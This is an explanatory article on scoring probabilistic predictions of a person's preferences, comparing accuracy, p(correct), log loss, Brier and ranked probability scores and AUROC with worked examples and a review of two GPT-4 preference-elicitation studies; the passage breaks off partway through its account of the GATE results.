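# Scoring predictions of a person's preferences: accuracy, probabilities and proper scoring rules

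## What an elicitation study predicts, and what accuracy leaves out

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions, or showing them choices, to learn what they prefer. Market researchers do it before a product launch, and designers of recommender systems and AI assistants do it so that software can choose on a user's behalf. Researchers can't check their findings against a person's true preferences directly, but they can predict answers the person hasn't given yet, collect those answers, and compare the two.

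The predictions are often probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a particular reader picks the article on battery chemistry. These are harder to score than yes-or-no predictions, because a single choice neither confirms nor refutes a 70% chance.

### The test from start to finish

Suppose a user, Marta, wants a news app to pick articles for her. For five minutes the app asks her questions, such as which subjects she follows and whether she would rather read a long report on a vaccine trial or a short one on an election. A predictor, the model that uses her answers to predict further ones, then receives the transcript and ten pairs of real articles that did not come up in the conversation. For each pair, it outputs the probability that Marta would prefer the first article. Marta then picks one article from each pair without seeing the predictions. Her picks are the held-out answers, and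 the evaluator scores the predictions against them.

Published studies follow this layout closely. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave each participant five minutes with one of several elicitation methods, some of which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write the questions. Participants then said whether they would like to read each of a set of held-out articles, and GPT-4 estimated the probability of each "yes" as a number between 0.0 and 1.0. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) also used five-minute sessions, but asked participants to choose between the two *New York Times* articles in each of 15 pairs. Evaluators can also use existing data. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) used seven completed choice surveys, held back three of each test respondent's choices, and revealed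 the others to the learning system one at a time.

The held-out questions must be new to the predictor and the same for every method being compared. The evaluator also needs a prediction made before any elicitation questions are asked, because a predictor that knows nothing about Marta can still do well by favouring whatever most readers like. Handa and colleagues therefore measured how far accuracy rose above that starting level. The score also depends on both the questions and the predictor. Good questions will score poorly if the predictor uses the answers badly, which is why Handa and colleagues fed the answers to the same questions into two different predictors.

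### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of held-out answers for which the person chose the option the predictor rated most probable. Market researchers call it the hit rate. With two options, the most probable one is whichever the predictor gives more than 50%.

Suppose that two predictors favour the same article in each of Marta's ten pairs, but one always gives its favourite a probability of 70% and the other always gives it 99%. Marta picks the favourite in seven pairs. Both predictors have an accuracy of 7 out of 10, because accuracy depends only on which article each predictor favours. Probabilities of 51%, 70% and 99% all count the same, and computing accuracy on more held-out answers would not recover the difference between them.

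The two predictors still differ in calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among answers given a probability of 70%, for example, about 70% should occur. The first predictor's probabilities imply seven correct predictions in ten, and the second's imply 9.9. Both got seven right. If 99% had been the right probability for each pair, and the answers were independent, three or more misses in ten would occur about once in 8,800 such tests. An app that acts without asking whenever a probability exceeds 95% would check with Marta on every pair if it used the first predictor. If it used the second, it would never check and would choose wrongly three times.

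Ten answers are enough to reject the 99% probabilities but far too few to confirm the 70% ones, because a predictor whose favourites were no better than coin tosses would still get seven or more right in 17% of such tests. If the order within each pair is random, a predictor can also be perfectly calibrated by always assigning 50% to the first article, without having learned anything about Marta. A useful score has to reward probabilities that move away from 50% and penalise those that move further than the answers justify. Unlike accuracy, log loss and the Brier score are calculated from the probabilities themselves, so they separate the two predictors.

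### Why an answer stays uncertain

Residual uncertainty is what remains unknown about a person's answer after elicitation. It has two sources. First, the predictor may not yet know the person well enough. If five minutes of elicitation never touched on cycling, the predictor can do little better than guess on a pair that includes a cycling article, even though Marta knows exactly which article she would read. Second, Marta may be inconsistent. If she saw the same pair next week, she might pick the other article because she is tired or because the two appeal to her about equally. This variation is called response noise, and further questioning would not remove it.

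A predictor might give a 70% chance that Marta will choose science over politics for either of two reasons. It may have learned a great deal about her, and she chooses science on about seven occasions in ten. Or she may always choose the same way, and the evidence so far makes it 70% likely that her fixed choice is science. One held-out answer can't distinguish these cases, and a score computed from that answer is the same in both. But the difference matters to whoever runs the interview, because one more question could settle the prediction in the second case and would barely improve it in the first.

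Commercial researchers treat response noise as normal. For a study of held-out questions, Sawtooth Software, which makes tools for survey-based choice research, created artificial respondents and added random error to their answers. The amount of error was consistent with how often real respondents give the same answer when asked a question again.

### Two models of choice

To turn what is known about a person into a probability, researchers usually assume that each option has a utility, a number for how much the person values it. They also assume that a larger gap in utility between options makes the choice more predictable. An article's utility can be a sum of weights, one for each feature it has. Suppose Marta's weights are 1.2 for science, 0.4 for politics and −0.5 for local sport.

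For pairs the standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Handa and colleagues used. Writing u(a) and u(b) for the two utilities:

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b))))

When Marta chooses between a science article and a politics article, the gap is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, and the probability that she picks science is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69. A gap of zero gives a probability of exactly 0.5.

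When there are more than two options, the multinomial logit model does the same job. Train (2003), in *Logit*, a chapter of his textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, describes logit as by far the easiest and most widely used model of discrete choice. With J options:

P(j chosen) = exp(u(j)) / (exp(u(1)) + exp(u(2)) + … + exp(u(J)))

If Marta sees all three kinds of article at once, the three exponentials are 3.32, 1.49 and 0.61, which add up to 5.42. Science has a probability of 3.32 / 5.42, or 0.61, politics 0.28 and sport 0.11. With only two options, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Under the formula, the odds between any two options don't depend on what else is on offer, so the odds of science over politics are about 2.2 to 1 whether or not the sport article is there. The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula from this property, called independence from irrelevant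 alternatives, in 1959.

These models represent both sources of residual uncertainty. Not knowing the person means not knowing the weights, so a careful predictor averages over many candidate sets of weights. Inconsistency enters through the formula, which gives 0.69 rather than 1 even when the weights are certain. But the randomness in the formula doesn't correspond exactly to inconsistency. Train splits utility into a part that the researcher knows up to some parameters and a remainder treated as random, which includes everything the model omits. If Marta reliably chooses articles with a map at the top and the model has no feature for maps, her habit will look like noise.

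These formulas also show where the 99% predictor could have come from. If all of Marta's weights are multiplied by six, science still ranks above politics and politics above sport, so every favourite and the accuracy stay the same. But the gap between science and politics grows to 4.8, which raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.99. For a predictor with a single fixed set of weights, accuracy depends only on the order of the utilities, not their size.

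The same pattern appears in real data. In one of the surveys that Arcanjo and colleagues used, bank customers chose between pairs of credit-card offers. Without data on any of the test customers' choices, two methods of deriving starting weights from a language model reached almost the same accuracy, 65.9% and 66.1%. Their log losses, where lower is better, were 0.666 and 0.758. Assigning 50% to every offer scores 0.693, so the second method had a worse log loss than that even though it predicted the customer's choice about two times in three.

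### The hit-rate dispute in choice modelling

Discrete-choice modelling and conjoint analysis faced this difficulty long before anyone interviewed users with a language model. Discrete-choice modelling is the statistical study of how people choose among a limited set of options, such as train, bus and car. In conjoint analysis, a related method in market research, respondents judge or choose between made-up products, and the analyst works out how much each attribute is worth to them. Hauser described the problem in 1978 in *Testing the Accuracy, Usefulness, and Significance of Probabilistic Choice Models*. The models predict probabilities between 0 and 1, but the analyst has to test them against choices that either happened or did not.

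A simple way to score a model's predictions is to count how often the option it rated most probable was the one chosen, a measure called "percent correctly predicted". Train's textbook became a standard reference for the case against it. Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026), in *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights*, cite him for the view that such measures are incomplete or even biased, because they ignore the probabilistic nature of the models. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred commuters a 70% chance of taking the train and a 30% chance of driving. It implies that about 70 will take the train and 30 will drive. Counting by the most probable option treats this as a prediction that all hundred will take the train, so the model is marked wrong about 30 times even though its probabilities may be exactly right. In political science, *Postestimation Uncertainty in Limited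 Dependent Variable Models* argues that researchers almost always report the percentage in a way that makes it look more precise than it is, and proposes another statistic in its place.

Choice modellers turned to the likelihood, the probability that the model gave to the whole set of choices people actually made. They add up the logarithms of the probabilities of the chosen options. For readability, they often convert this total into the likelihood ratio index, which is 1 minus the model's log-likelihood divided by that of a model that guesses at random. Hauser's paper used information theory to interpret the index as the percentage of uncertainty that the model explains. For the predictor that assigned 70% to each of Marta's ten pairs and was right seven times, the index is 0.12.

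That figure partly explains why hit rates are still used. Clients understand "seven out of ten" at once, but 0.12 sounds like failure to them, even when the predictor's probabilities were as good as they could be. Much of this testing is done for an audience. Sawtooth Software recommends held-out choice tasks partly because predicting the total choices reasonably well gives analysts and their clients more confidence in the model, especially when they are new to the method.

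There were also better reasons to use accuracy. Muñoz and colleagues point out that log-likelihoods can't be compared across datasets, because they depend on the number of options and the sample size. Some machine-learning methods also don't output the probabilities needed to calculate a log-likelihood. In *Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2021) ran 105 methods on travel data and chose accuracy because almost no other measure allowed a comparison across so many. Accuracy also suits systems that must give a yes or a no, such as passport gates, because the most probable option determines the answer.

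Researchers who favored likelihood also had a weakness in their method, because they computed it on the same choices they had used to fit the model. Parady, Ory and Walker (2020), in *The overreliance on statistical goodness-of-fit and under-reliance on model validation*, reviewed transport studies from 2014 to 2018 and found that 92% reported goodness of fit, but only 18.1% reported validation results. A hit rate on held-out questions is crude, but it does test prediction. An analyst can also compute the likelihood on held-out answers, so there is no need to choose between a finer measure and a test of prediction.

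Conjoint researchers tried pairing the hit rate with a second measure. *The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice*, a large national study from 1993, judged elicitation techniques by individual hit rates and by the average error in predicted market shares. Predicted shares use the probabilities, but errors about individuals can cancel in the total. If 70% of commuters choose an option, a model that gives every commuter a 70% probability of choosing it gets the share right without distinguishing between them. The measure is therefore a poor guide to whether the predictor learned anything about Marta from an interview.

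Current software still offers the hit rate. *validateHOT*, a package for analysing held-out choice tasks (Schramm and Lichters, 2025), lists it next to the "mean hit probability", the average probability that the model gave to the option each person chose. Li and colleagues used the same measure for their news readers, under the name p(correct). Unlike the hit rate, it distinguishes a 70% prediction from a 99% one, but it does not always give the honest predictor the better score.

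## Choosing the score: accuracy, p(correct), log loss or Brier score

In Marta's ten pairs, the overconfident predictor gave a probability of 0.99 to seven of her picks and 0.01 to the other three. Its p(correct), the average of those ten probabilities, is 0.696. The predictor that gave its favourite 70% every time, and was right exactly 70% of the time, gets only 0.58. An evaluator using p(correct) would therefore choose the overconfident predictor for Marta's news app. Collecting more answers would not help, because the problem is how the score combines a probability with an outcome.

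### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the answer that followed into a number. By 1950, meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about what a good rule should do, because they had to grade forecasters who knew how the grading worked. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what they expected, since it was often easier to work out the effect on the score than to analyse the weather. Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this.

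Statisticians later made that wish into a definition. Suppose Marta says yes to an article with probability q, and the predictor states p. Write L(p, yes) and L(p, no) for the penalty after each answer, with lower being better. The expected penalty is:

q × L(p, yes) + (1 − q) × L(p, no)

The scoring rule is proper if, whatever q is, no report p has a lower expected penalty than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. The algebra is the same whether q is the predictor's own belief or how often Marta actually says yes. Reporting its belief therefore gives the predictor the best expected score under that belief, and matching her actual behaviour gives it the best long-run score.

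The standard reference is Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, issued as a technical report in 2005 and published as a journal article in 2007. They trace the general idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, and the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. They treat scores as rewards, so higher is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work has switched to penalties, where lower is better. Anyone comparing published figures has to check first which convention each source uses.

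### The expected value of each score

When scored by accuracy, a report above 0.5 is right with probability q and a report below 0.5 is right with probability 1 − q. If q is 0.7, every report above 0.5 therefore has an expected accuracy of 70%. The honest report of 0.7 ties with the others for the best expected score, so accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, stress this because some blog posts had called accuracy improper, though they still consider it a seriously limited measure.

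The p(correct) for one answer is p if Marta says yes and 1 − p if she says no. Its expected value is:

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1) × p

This is a straight line in p, so its highest point is at one end. The line rises if q is above 0.5, making 1 the best report, and falls if q is below 0.5, making 0 the best report. If q is exactly 0.5, the line is flat, and a predictor that reports 99% gets the same expected score as one that reports 50%. When q is 0.7, reporting 1 gives a higher expected score than honestly reporting 0.7, so p(correct) is not proper.

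Log loss has the expected value:

−q × ln(p) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is (p − q) / (p × (1 − p)). It is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the curve has a single lowest point, at p = q.

For the Brier score, multiplying out the squares gives:

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q × (1 − q) doesn't depend on the prediction. The other term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Log loss and the Brier score are therefore both strictly proper.

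The table shows the expected value of each score when Marta says yes with probability 0.7. Higher is better for accuracy and p(correct), and lower is better for log loss and Brier score. A prediction of 0.50 favours neither answer, so the table assumes that the predictor guesses.

| Stated probability of yes | Accuracy | p(correct) | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
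| 0.70 | 70% | 0.580 | 0.611 | 0.210 |
| 0.99 | 70% | 0.696 | 1.389 | 0.294 |
| 1.00 | 70% | 0.700 | infinite | 0.300 |

The 99% predictor does worse on both strictly proper scores than one that always says 50%. On p(correct) it does far better than the honest predictor, and the best strategy is to claim complete certainty every time. Brier told forecasters that they would be fooling only themselves if they tried to beat his score that way, by "putting down only zeros and unities".

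A log loss of 0.611 and a Brier score of 0.210 are also the best expected scores for any predictor whose only information is that Marta says yes 70% of the time, so even perfect probabilities would have a log loss well above zero here.

Leonard Savage published a general account of proper scores in 1971, which Gneiting and Raftery restate rigorously. For yes-or-no answers, the account can be shown on a graph that treats scores as rewards and plots an honest predictor's expected score against q. For the Brier score and log loss with their signs reversed, this gives a smooth, bowl-shaped curve. If the report stays fixed at p while q varies, the expected score is a straight line that meets the curve at q = p. A scoring rule is proper when no such line rises above the curve, and strictly proper when each line touches the curve only at q = p.

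With accuracy, the "bowl" is a V with straight arms, and the line for any report above 0.5 lies along all of one arm, so those reports tie. With p(correct), the honest predictor's curve is a proper bowl, but the lines cut through it. The line for a report of 0.8, for example, is above the curve when p is just below 0.8. A predictor that believes the probability is 0.75 therefore gains by reporting 0.8, and would gain more by reporting 0.9.

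### What p(correct) measures

For two options, p(correct) is one minus the mean absolute error. If a predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and Marta says yes, which counts as 1, the error is 0.3 and p(correct) is 0.7. If she says no, the error is 0.7 and p(correct) is 0.3. Brehmer and Gneiting show that both scores are improper and that the best report under either is 0 or 1. They also show that if a predictor always makes that report, its score becomes its accuracy.

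P(correct) can also be read as the expected match rate of an app that answers at random according to its predicted probabilities. When p is 0.7, for example, the app says yes seven times in ten instead of always giving the most probable answer. The chance that its answer matches Marta's is the probability it gave to her actual answer, and the average of this over all answers is p(correct). The honest 70% predictor gets 0.58 because random draws match 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 of the time, whereas always guessing the favourite would match 0.7 of the time. So p(correct) is a sensible measure for a system that answers at random in this way, such as a simulated survey respondent, if the only aim is to match as many individual answers as possible.

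The same thing happens with more options. Marta's weights for three articles gave probabilities of 0.61 for science, 0.28 for politics and 0.11 for sport. Reporting these honestly gives an expected p(correct) of 0.61² + 0.28² + 0.11², or 0.46, while putting all the probability on science raises it to 0.61. For predictions over a continuous range, Gneiting and Raftery discuss the equivalent measure, the "linear score". They reject it despite its intuitive appeal because it encourages forecasters to overstate the probability of the values they think most likely.

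An improper score such as p(correct) can also rank a less informed predictor above a better informed one. If one predictor picks Marta's favourite correctly 80% of the time and always gives its pick a probability of 80%, its expected p(correct) is 0.68. A second predictor that is correct only 70% of the time but always gives its pick an overconfident 99% has a higher expected p(correct), 0.696. Wu and Hartline (2024) give this kind of misranking in *Elicitation GPT* as a reason for training machine-learning models with proper scores.

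People learn to misreport their beliefs when an improper rule rewards it. Bessler (1989) had subjects forecast under such a rule in a laboratory, after screening out those whose attitude to the rewards would have confused the result. Over many periods they behaved as the theory predicts, although inexperienced subjects sometimes missed the best strategy at first. Deliberate exaggeration is less of a worry with a language model, because it usually has no information about how its probabilities will be scored.

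But researchers try several prompts, models and settings and keep whichever scores best. If they choose on p(correct), they will tend to keep the settings that produce extreme probabilities, even if they aren't trying to game the score. Multiplying all of Marta's weights by six, as in the earlier example, moves the probability of science over politics from 0.69 to 0.99. If 0.69 was right, the change raises the expected p(correct) from 0.57 to 0.69 but adds no information about her preferences.

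The case for p(correct) is strongest when all the predictors are well calibrated. If p equals q on every question, the expected p(correct) is one minus twice the expected Brier score, so both scores rank the predictors in the same order. For the honest predictor in the table, this formula gives 1 − 2 × 0.210 = 0.58, which matches its p(correct). For the 99% predictor it gives 0.41, far below its p(correct) of 0.696. As a rough check, a predictor is probably overconfident if its p(correct) is well above one minus twice its Brier score.

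If the predictor gives zero probability to one of the person's actual answers, total p(correct) falls by at most one point, whereas log loss becomes infinite. P(correct) is also easy to explain to a client ("it gave her actual answer 58% on average"), although the client will probably take it to mean something closer to accuracy.

### Two averages of the same numbers

Log loss and p(correct) both start from the list of probabilities that the predictor gave to the person's actual answers. The difference is in the averaging. To get p(correct), the evaluator adds up the probabilities and divides by how many there are, which is the arithmetic mean. Log loss corresponds to the geometric mean: multiply the n probabilities together and take the nth root. In symbols:

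geometric mean = exp(−log loss)

For Marta's ten picks, the geometric mean is 0.54 for the 70% predictor and 0.25 for the 99% predictor. The 99% predictor scores lower because each of its three values of 0.01 divides the product by a hundred, and its seven values of 0.99 can't make up for that as they can in a sum.

If the answers are independent given the predictions, the product is also the likelihood that choice modellers use. It is about 0.0022 for the 70% predictor and about 0.0000009 for the 99% predictor, so Marta's ten picks were nearly 2,400 times as probable under the 70% predictor. Multiplying the difference between the log losses by ten and taking the exponential gives the same ratio.

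Perplexity is another way to write log loss, common in work on language models:

perplexity = exp(log loss)

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean, and lower is better. A predictor that spreads its probability evenly over k options has a perplexity of k, so people often read it as the number of equally likely options the predictor was choosing among. On Marta's pairs, the 70% predictor has a perplexity of 1.84 and the 99% predictor has 4.01. With two options, a perplexity above 2 is worse than giving each option 50%. Perplexity ranks predictors in the same order as log loss on the same answers and adds no information.

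Some papers give log loss in bits instead of nats, using logarithms to base 2. Dividing a score in nats by 0.693 converts it to bits, so the coin toss scores exactly 1 bit and the honest predictor 0.88. Log loss is also called cross-entropy in machine learning and the ignorance score in meteorology.

### Log loss compared with the Brier score

Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, so neither gives a predictor a reason to misreport its probabilities. They differ in how heavily they penalize each kind of mistake, and they differ most on confident errors. The table gives the penalty for a single answer on a two-option question.

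| Probability given to the actual answer | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.810 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.980 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.998 |
| 0.000001 | 13.82 | 1.000 |
| 0 | infinite | 1.000 |

The Brier penalty is almost at its maximum when the probability assigned to the person's actual answer falls to 1%, but log loss keeps rising without limit as that probability approaches zero. If the prediction assigns zero probability to even one answer the person gives, the average log loss is infinite, however good the other predictions were. Evaluators therefore often cap the probabilities, for example at 1% and 99%, before computing log loss.

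Under log loss, a single confident mistake can decide which predictor scores better. Suppose one predictor gets 40 of 50 pairs right. It gives its favourite 80% every time except once, when it gives 99.9% and is wrong. A second predictor gets 36 right and gives its favourite 72% every time. The first has a clearly better Brier score (0.167 against 0.202) but a worse log loss (0.606 against 0.593). If it had given 80% on that one pair too, its log loss would have been 0.500.

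Whether that result is fair depends on how the probabilities will be used. Predictions made at 99.9% should be wrong about once in a thousand times, so if a predictor's only such prediction is wrong, there is good reason to distrust its extreme probabilities. The evaluator needs to know this if the app will spend Marta's money whenever a probability is that high. Marta may have tapped the wrong article by mistake, but a predictor that allowed for such slips would rarely give a probability of 99.9%. Still, with only 50 answers, a ranking that depends on one slip is unreliable, and the Brier score gives the steadier comparison.

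The Brier score penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally, while log loss penalizes overconfidence more. Stating 0.99 when the right probability is 0.7 adds 0.084 to the expected Brier score, and so does stating 0.7 when the right probability is 0.99. The same errors add 0.778 and 0.309 to the expected log loss, respectively. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, credits Savage with showing that the Brier score, which he calls the quadratic rule, is the only proper rule with this symmetry for yes-or-no questions.

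Log loss is also more sensitive than the Brier score to small errors near certainty. Predicting 95% when the true probability is 99% adds the same expected penalty under the Brier score as predicting 54% when it is 50%. Under log loss, the first error adds nearly eight times as much as the second. Both scores average the losses from decisions over the thresholds at which a system might act, and log loss gives extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

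### Questions with three or more options

With two options, the probability of the actual answer fixes the probability of the other one. With three, it leaves open how the predictor divided the rest. The Brier score then becomes a sum over all the options:

Brier sum = (p(1) − y(1))² + (p(2) − y(2))² + … + (p(J) − y(J))²

Here y is 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the others. Brier originally proposed this formula, which gives scores from 0 to 2. On a two-option question, the score is double that of the one-option version in the tables above, so always predicting 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. Published Brier scores use both versions.

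Suppose Marta chooses among science, politics and sport, and picks science. One predictor gave science 0.5 and the others 0.25 each. A second gave science 0.5, politics 0.5 and sport 0. Both have a log loss of 0.693, because log loss uses only the probability of the chosen option. Statisticians call such a score local. Their Brier scores, summed over the three options, are 0.375 and 0.5, so the first predictor, which spread its remaining probability evenly, does better.

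According to Bickel, Shuford and colleagues proved in 1966 that with more than two options, the logarithmic rule is the only proper rule whose score depends only on the probability given to the true option. The statistician José Bernardo defended this property on principle in 1979, arguing that when others judge a scientist's conclusion, only the probability the scientist gave to the truth should count. Gneiting and Raftery consider this open to debate and point out that atmospheric scientists have argued the opposite.

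For a test of preferences, there is a good practical argument for Bernardo's position. Marta's choice of science is no evidence about whether she would have taken politics over sport, so it is hard to see why the split between them should affect the score. The Brier sum can even be worse for the predictor that gave her choice a higher probability. A prediction of 0.45 for science and 0.275 for each of the others has a Brier sum of 0.454, which is better than the 0.5 for a prediction of 0.5 for science and 0.5 for politics. Bickel remarks that students would see such a result as unfair in an exam.

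Bickel's evidence comes partly from real exams. In an introductory graduate course at Stanford, students assigned a probability to each of four possible answers to 15 questions, and the instructors graded them with the logarithmic rule. Bickel rescored five years of results, from 1,030 students, with the quadratic rule. The two rules gave almost the same ranking of students by total exam score, with a rank correlation of 0.991, where 1 means identical order. On individual questions, the correlation ranged from 0.906 to 0.999. Agreement was weaker in an older experiment by Staël von Holstein, in which 72 people forecast stock prices in five categories and the correlation ranged from 0.768 to 0.938 over ten sessions.

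These figures suggest that choosing between log loss and the Brier score will rarely change the overall result of a large study. The choice matters more when the evaluator compares predictors for a single person who gave only ten or fifteen held-out answers.

### Ordered answers

Many preference questions have ordered answers, such as a rating from 1 to 5. Suppose Marta rates an article 4. One predictor gave a probability of 0.4 to a 4 and 0.6 to a 5. Another gave 0.4 to a 4 and 0.6 to a 1. Both get the same log loss and the same Brier score, though the first predictor put its remaining probability closer to Marta's rating.

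The ranked probability score takes the order into account. It replaces the rating with a series of yes-or-no questions: is the rating at most 1, at most 2, at most 3, at most 4? For each question the evaluator adds up the predictor's probabilities to that point, compares the total with what happened, and squares the gap:

ranked probability score = (F(1) − O(1))² + (F(2) − O(2))² + … + (F(K−1) − O(K−1))²

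K is the number of possible ratings, F(k) is the stated probability of a rating of k or lower, and O(k) is 1 if the actual rating was k or lower and 0 otherwise. For k = 1 to 4, the values of O(k) are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The predictor that favoured 5 has F(k) values of 0, 0, 0 and 0.4, which differ from O(k) only at k = 4, so its score is 0.6² = 0.36. The predictor that favoured 1 has values of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 1. The first three each differ from O(k) by 0.6, so its score is 3 × 0.36 = 1.08. Some authors divide the sum by K − 1, which gives 0.09 and 0.27.

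Because the score is a sum of Brier scores, forecasters still get the best expected score by reporting their honest probabilities. *Another look at proper scoring rules for probability forecasts* (Wilson, 2008) lists it among the proper scores commonly used in meteorology. It is the natural choice for rating scales but makes no sense for unordered options, such as three articles on different subjects.

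For answers on a continuous scale, such as the most a customer would pay for a subscription, the equivalent is the continuous ranked probability score, which Gneiting and Raftery describe as the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. When a predictor gives a single figure, this score equals the absolute error. An evaluator can therefore compare a prediction of €8 with a full probability distribution, and both scores will be in euros.

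### What AUROC leaves out

Studies of yes-or-no predictions often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of actual yeses that the predictor correctly predicts against the share of actual noes that it wrongly predicts as yes, as the threshold for predicting yes moves from strict to lenient. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave a higher number to a random article Marta said yes to than to a random article she said no to, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5, and a score of 1 means that every yes article ranked above every no article.

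Suppose the predictor gave four articles probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and Marta said yes to the first and third. There are four ways to pair a yes with a no, and the yes article has the higher probability in three of them, so AUROC is 0.75. Halving the probabilities to 0.45, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.15 keeps them in the same order, so AUROC is still 0.75. But every probability is now below 0.5, so the predicted answer is now no for every article, and accuracy falls from three in four to two in four. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it can't detect miscalibration. Wilson's teaching slides, *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, list the ROC curve under discrimination, separately from the Brier score and from checks of reliability.

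AUROC suits an app that only has to put the most promising articles at the top of a list, but not one that must decide when to ask Marta first. It can also mislead when an evaluator pools answers from many people. If Ben says yes to nearly everything and Marta to very little, a predictor that has learned only this difference will rank Ben's articles above Marta's and get an AUROC well over 0.5, even though it can't rank the articles for either of them. Computing AUROC separately for each person avoids the problem.

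### Reporting the scores

For most preference tests, log loss is the best main score to report. It is strictly proper, minimizing it maximizes the likelihood, and with several options it depends only on the probability the predictor gave to the answer the person chose. The Brier score should be reported too, and should become the main score when a few confident errors dominate the total log loss or when the predictor states probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. For ratings, the ranked probability score can replace both. Accuracy is also worth reporting, and it is the right measure for a system that must act on the most probable answer when all mistakes are equally bad.

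Any of these scores is hard to interpret without a comparison on the same questions. If Marta is almost equally likely to choose either option in every pair, even a predictor that knows her exact probabilities has a Brier score of about 0.25. If she has strong views, the same predictor may score 0.05. Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing scores from different sets of forecasts confuses how good the predictor was with how predictable the outcomes were. In Brier's own worked example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his 0-to-2 scale, while giving a 30% chance every time, the actual frequency of rain, would have scored 0.42.

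Researchers often turn such a comparison into a percentage, called a skill score:

skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

The honest predictor's skill relative to a constant 50% is 12% on log loss and 16% on the Brier score. Choice modellers call the log loss version the likelihood ratio index. Gneiting and Raftery caution that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from hedging fades as the number of forecasts grows. A constant 50% is a safe reference for two-option questions because it receives the same score whatever the person answers. The score of a base-rate predictor, which gives everyone the population's answer frequencies, varies with the person's answers. When that is the reference, it is safer to report the plain difference between the two scores, which stays proper because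 the tested predictor's forecasts can't change the reference score.

The evaluator should choose the headline score before seeing any results, and should keep every stated probability along with the answer that followed so that anyone can compute the other scores later. Published averages are much less useful, because a reader who has only a predictor's accuracy and p(correct) can't work out its log loss.

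## Two studies of language-model interviews and the scores they used

In a study released in October 2023, Li and colleagues scored language-model interviews mainly with p(correct). Five months later Handa and colleagues, including Li and all three of Li's coauthors, scored similar interviews with accuracy. Both studies used GPT-4, so the interview methods might rank differently with a current model, but the scores would have the same problems with any model.

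### The GATE interviews

Li and colleagues call their approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. A language model writes each question based on the conversation so far. The study compared three versions. In one, GPT-4 invented examples for the participant to judge, such as an article on fusion cooking. In another it wrote yes-or-no questions, and in the third it wrote open-ended ones, for example about the participant's hobbies.

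Other participants had no interviewer. Some spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about what they wanted. For the news task, two more groups labelled real articles from a collection of 160,000. One group saw randomly chosen articles, and the other saw articles from 15 clusters in rotation, so that the topics varied.

The study had 388 participants. Each used one method for one task, which left between 19 and 31 people in each group.

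| Task | Participants | Held-out questions | What the participant judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 183 | 16 | Whether they would like to read an article |
| Morality | 121 | 28 | Whether stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable in a given situation |
| Email | 84 | 54 | Whether a string of text looks like a well-formed address |

The email task tests what people believe about a format more than what they prefer, but the scoring is the same.

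GPT-4 received the transcript and one held-out question for each prediction. The prompt defined 0 as "definitely not interested" and 1 as "definitely interested", and included an instruction to make a best guess if uncertain.

### Scoring an interview over time

Li and colleagues wanted to reward interviews for how quickly they reveal a person's preferences as well as how much they reveal. They made new predictions from the transcript after each minute, and subtracted the p(correct) that GPT-4 had achieved before the interview from the p(correct) of each new set. The main score is the area under the curve of these gains over time.

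The table shows two invented interviews, with the gain in p(correct) after each minute.

| Interview | 1 min | 2 min | 3 min | 4 min | 5 min | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.275 |
| Slow | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.135 |

The areas come from joining the points with straight lines, starting from zero. Dividing by five minutes gives the average gain over the interview, 0.055 for the quick one and 0.027 for the slow one. The quick interview has twice the area even though the slow one ends with a higher gain. Ranking the interviews by area is right if users tend to leave early, but the final gain is the better guide if they always complete the five minutes.

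The researchers left out the time participants spent waiting for GPT-4 to respond, so some interviews stopped short of five minutes. For those interviews, they extended the last value to the five-minute mark, which affects the end of the curve.

### What the interviews achieved

The interviews raised p(correct) in all three tasks and with all three kinds of question. The gains were significant at the 5% level for every kind of question in the news and morality tasks, but in the email task only for interviews built on invented examples.

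Li and colleagues compared the methods with permutation tests, which reshuffle participants between two groups many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. Open-ended questions did best in the news task, where they significantly outperformed both kinds of article labelling and the written paragraphs. In the morality task, the interviews did about as well as the paragraphs. GATE also significantly outperformed the paragraphs in the email task, but this result is less impressive because the paragraphs were the only alternative there, and GPT-4 predicted slightly worse with them than with no information.

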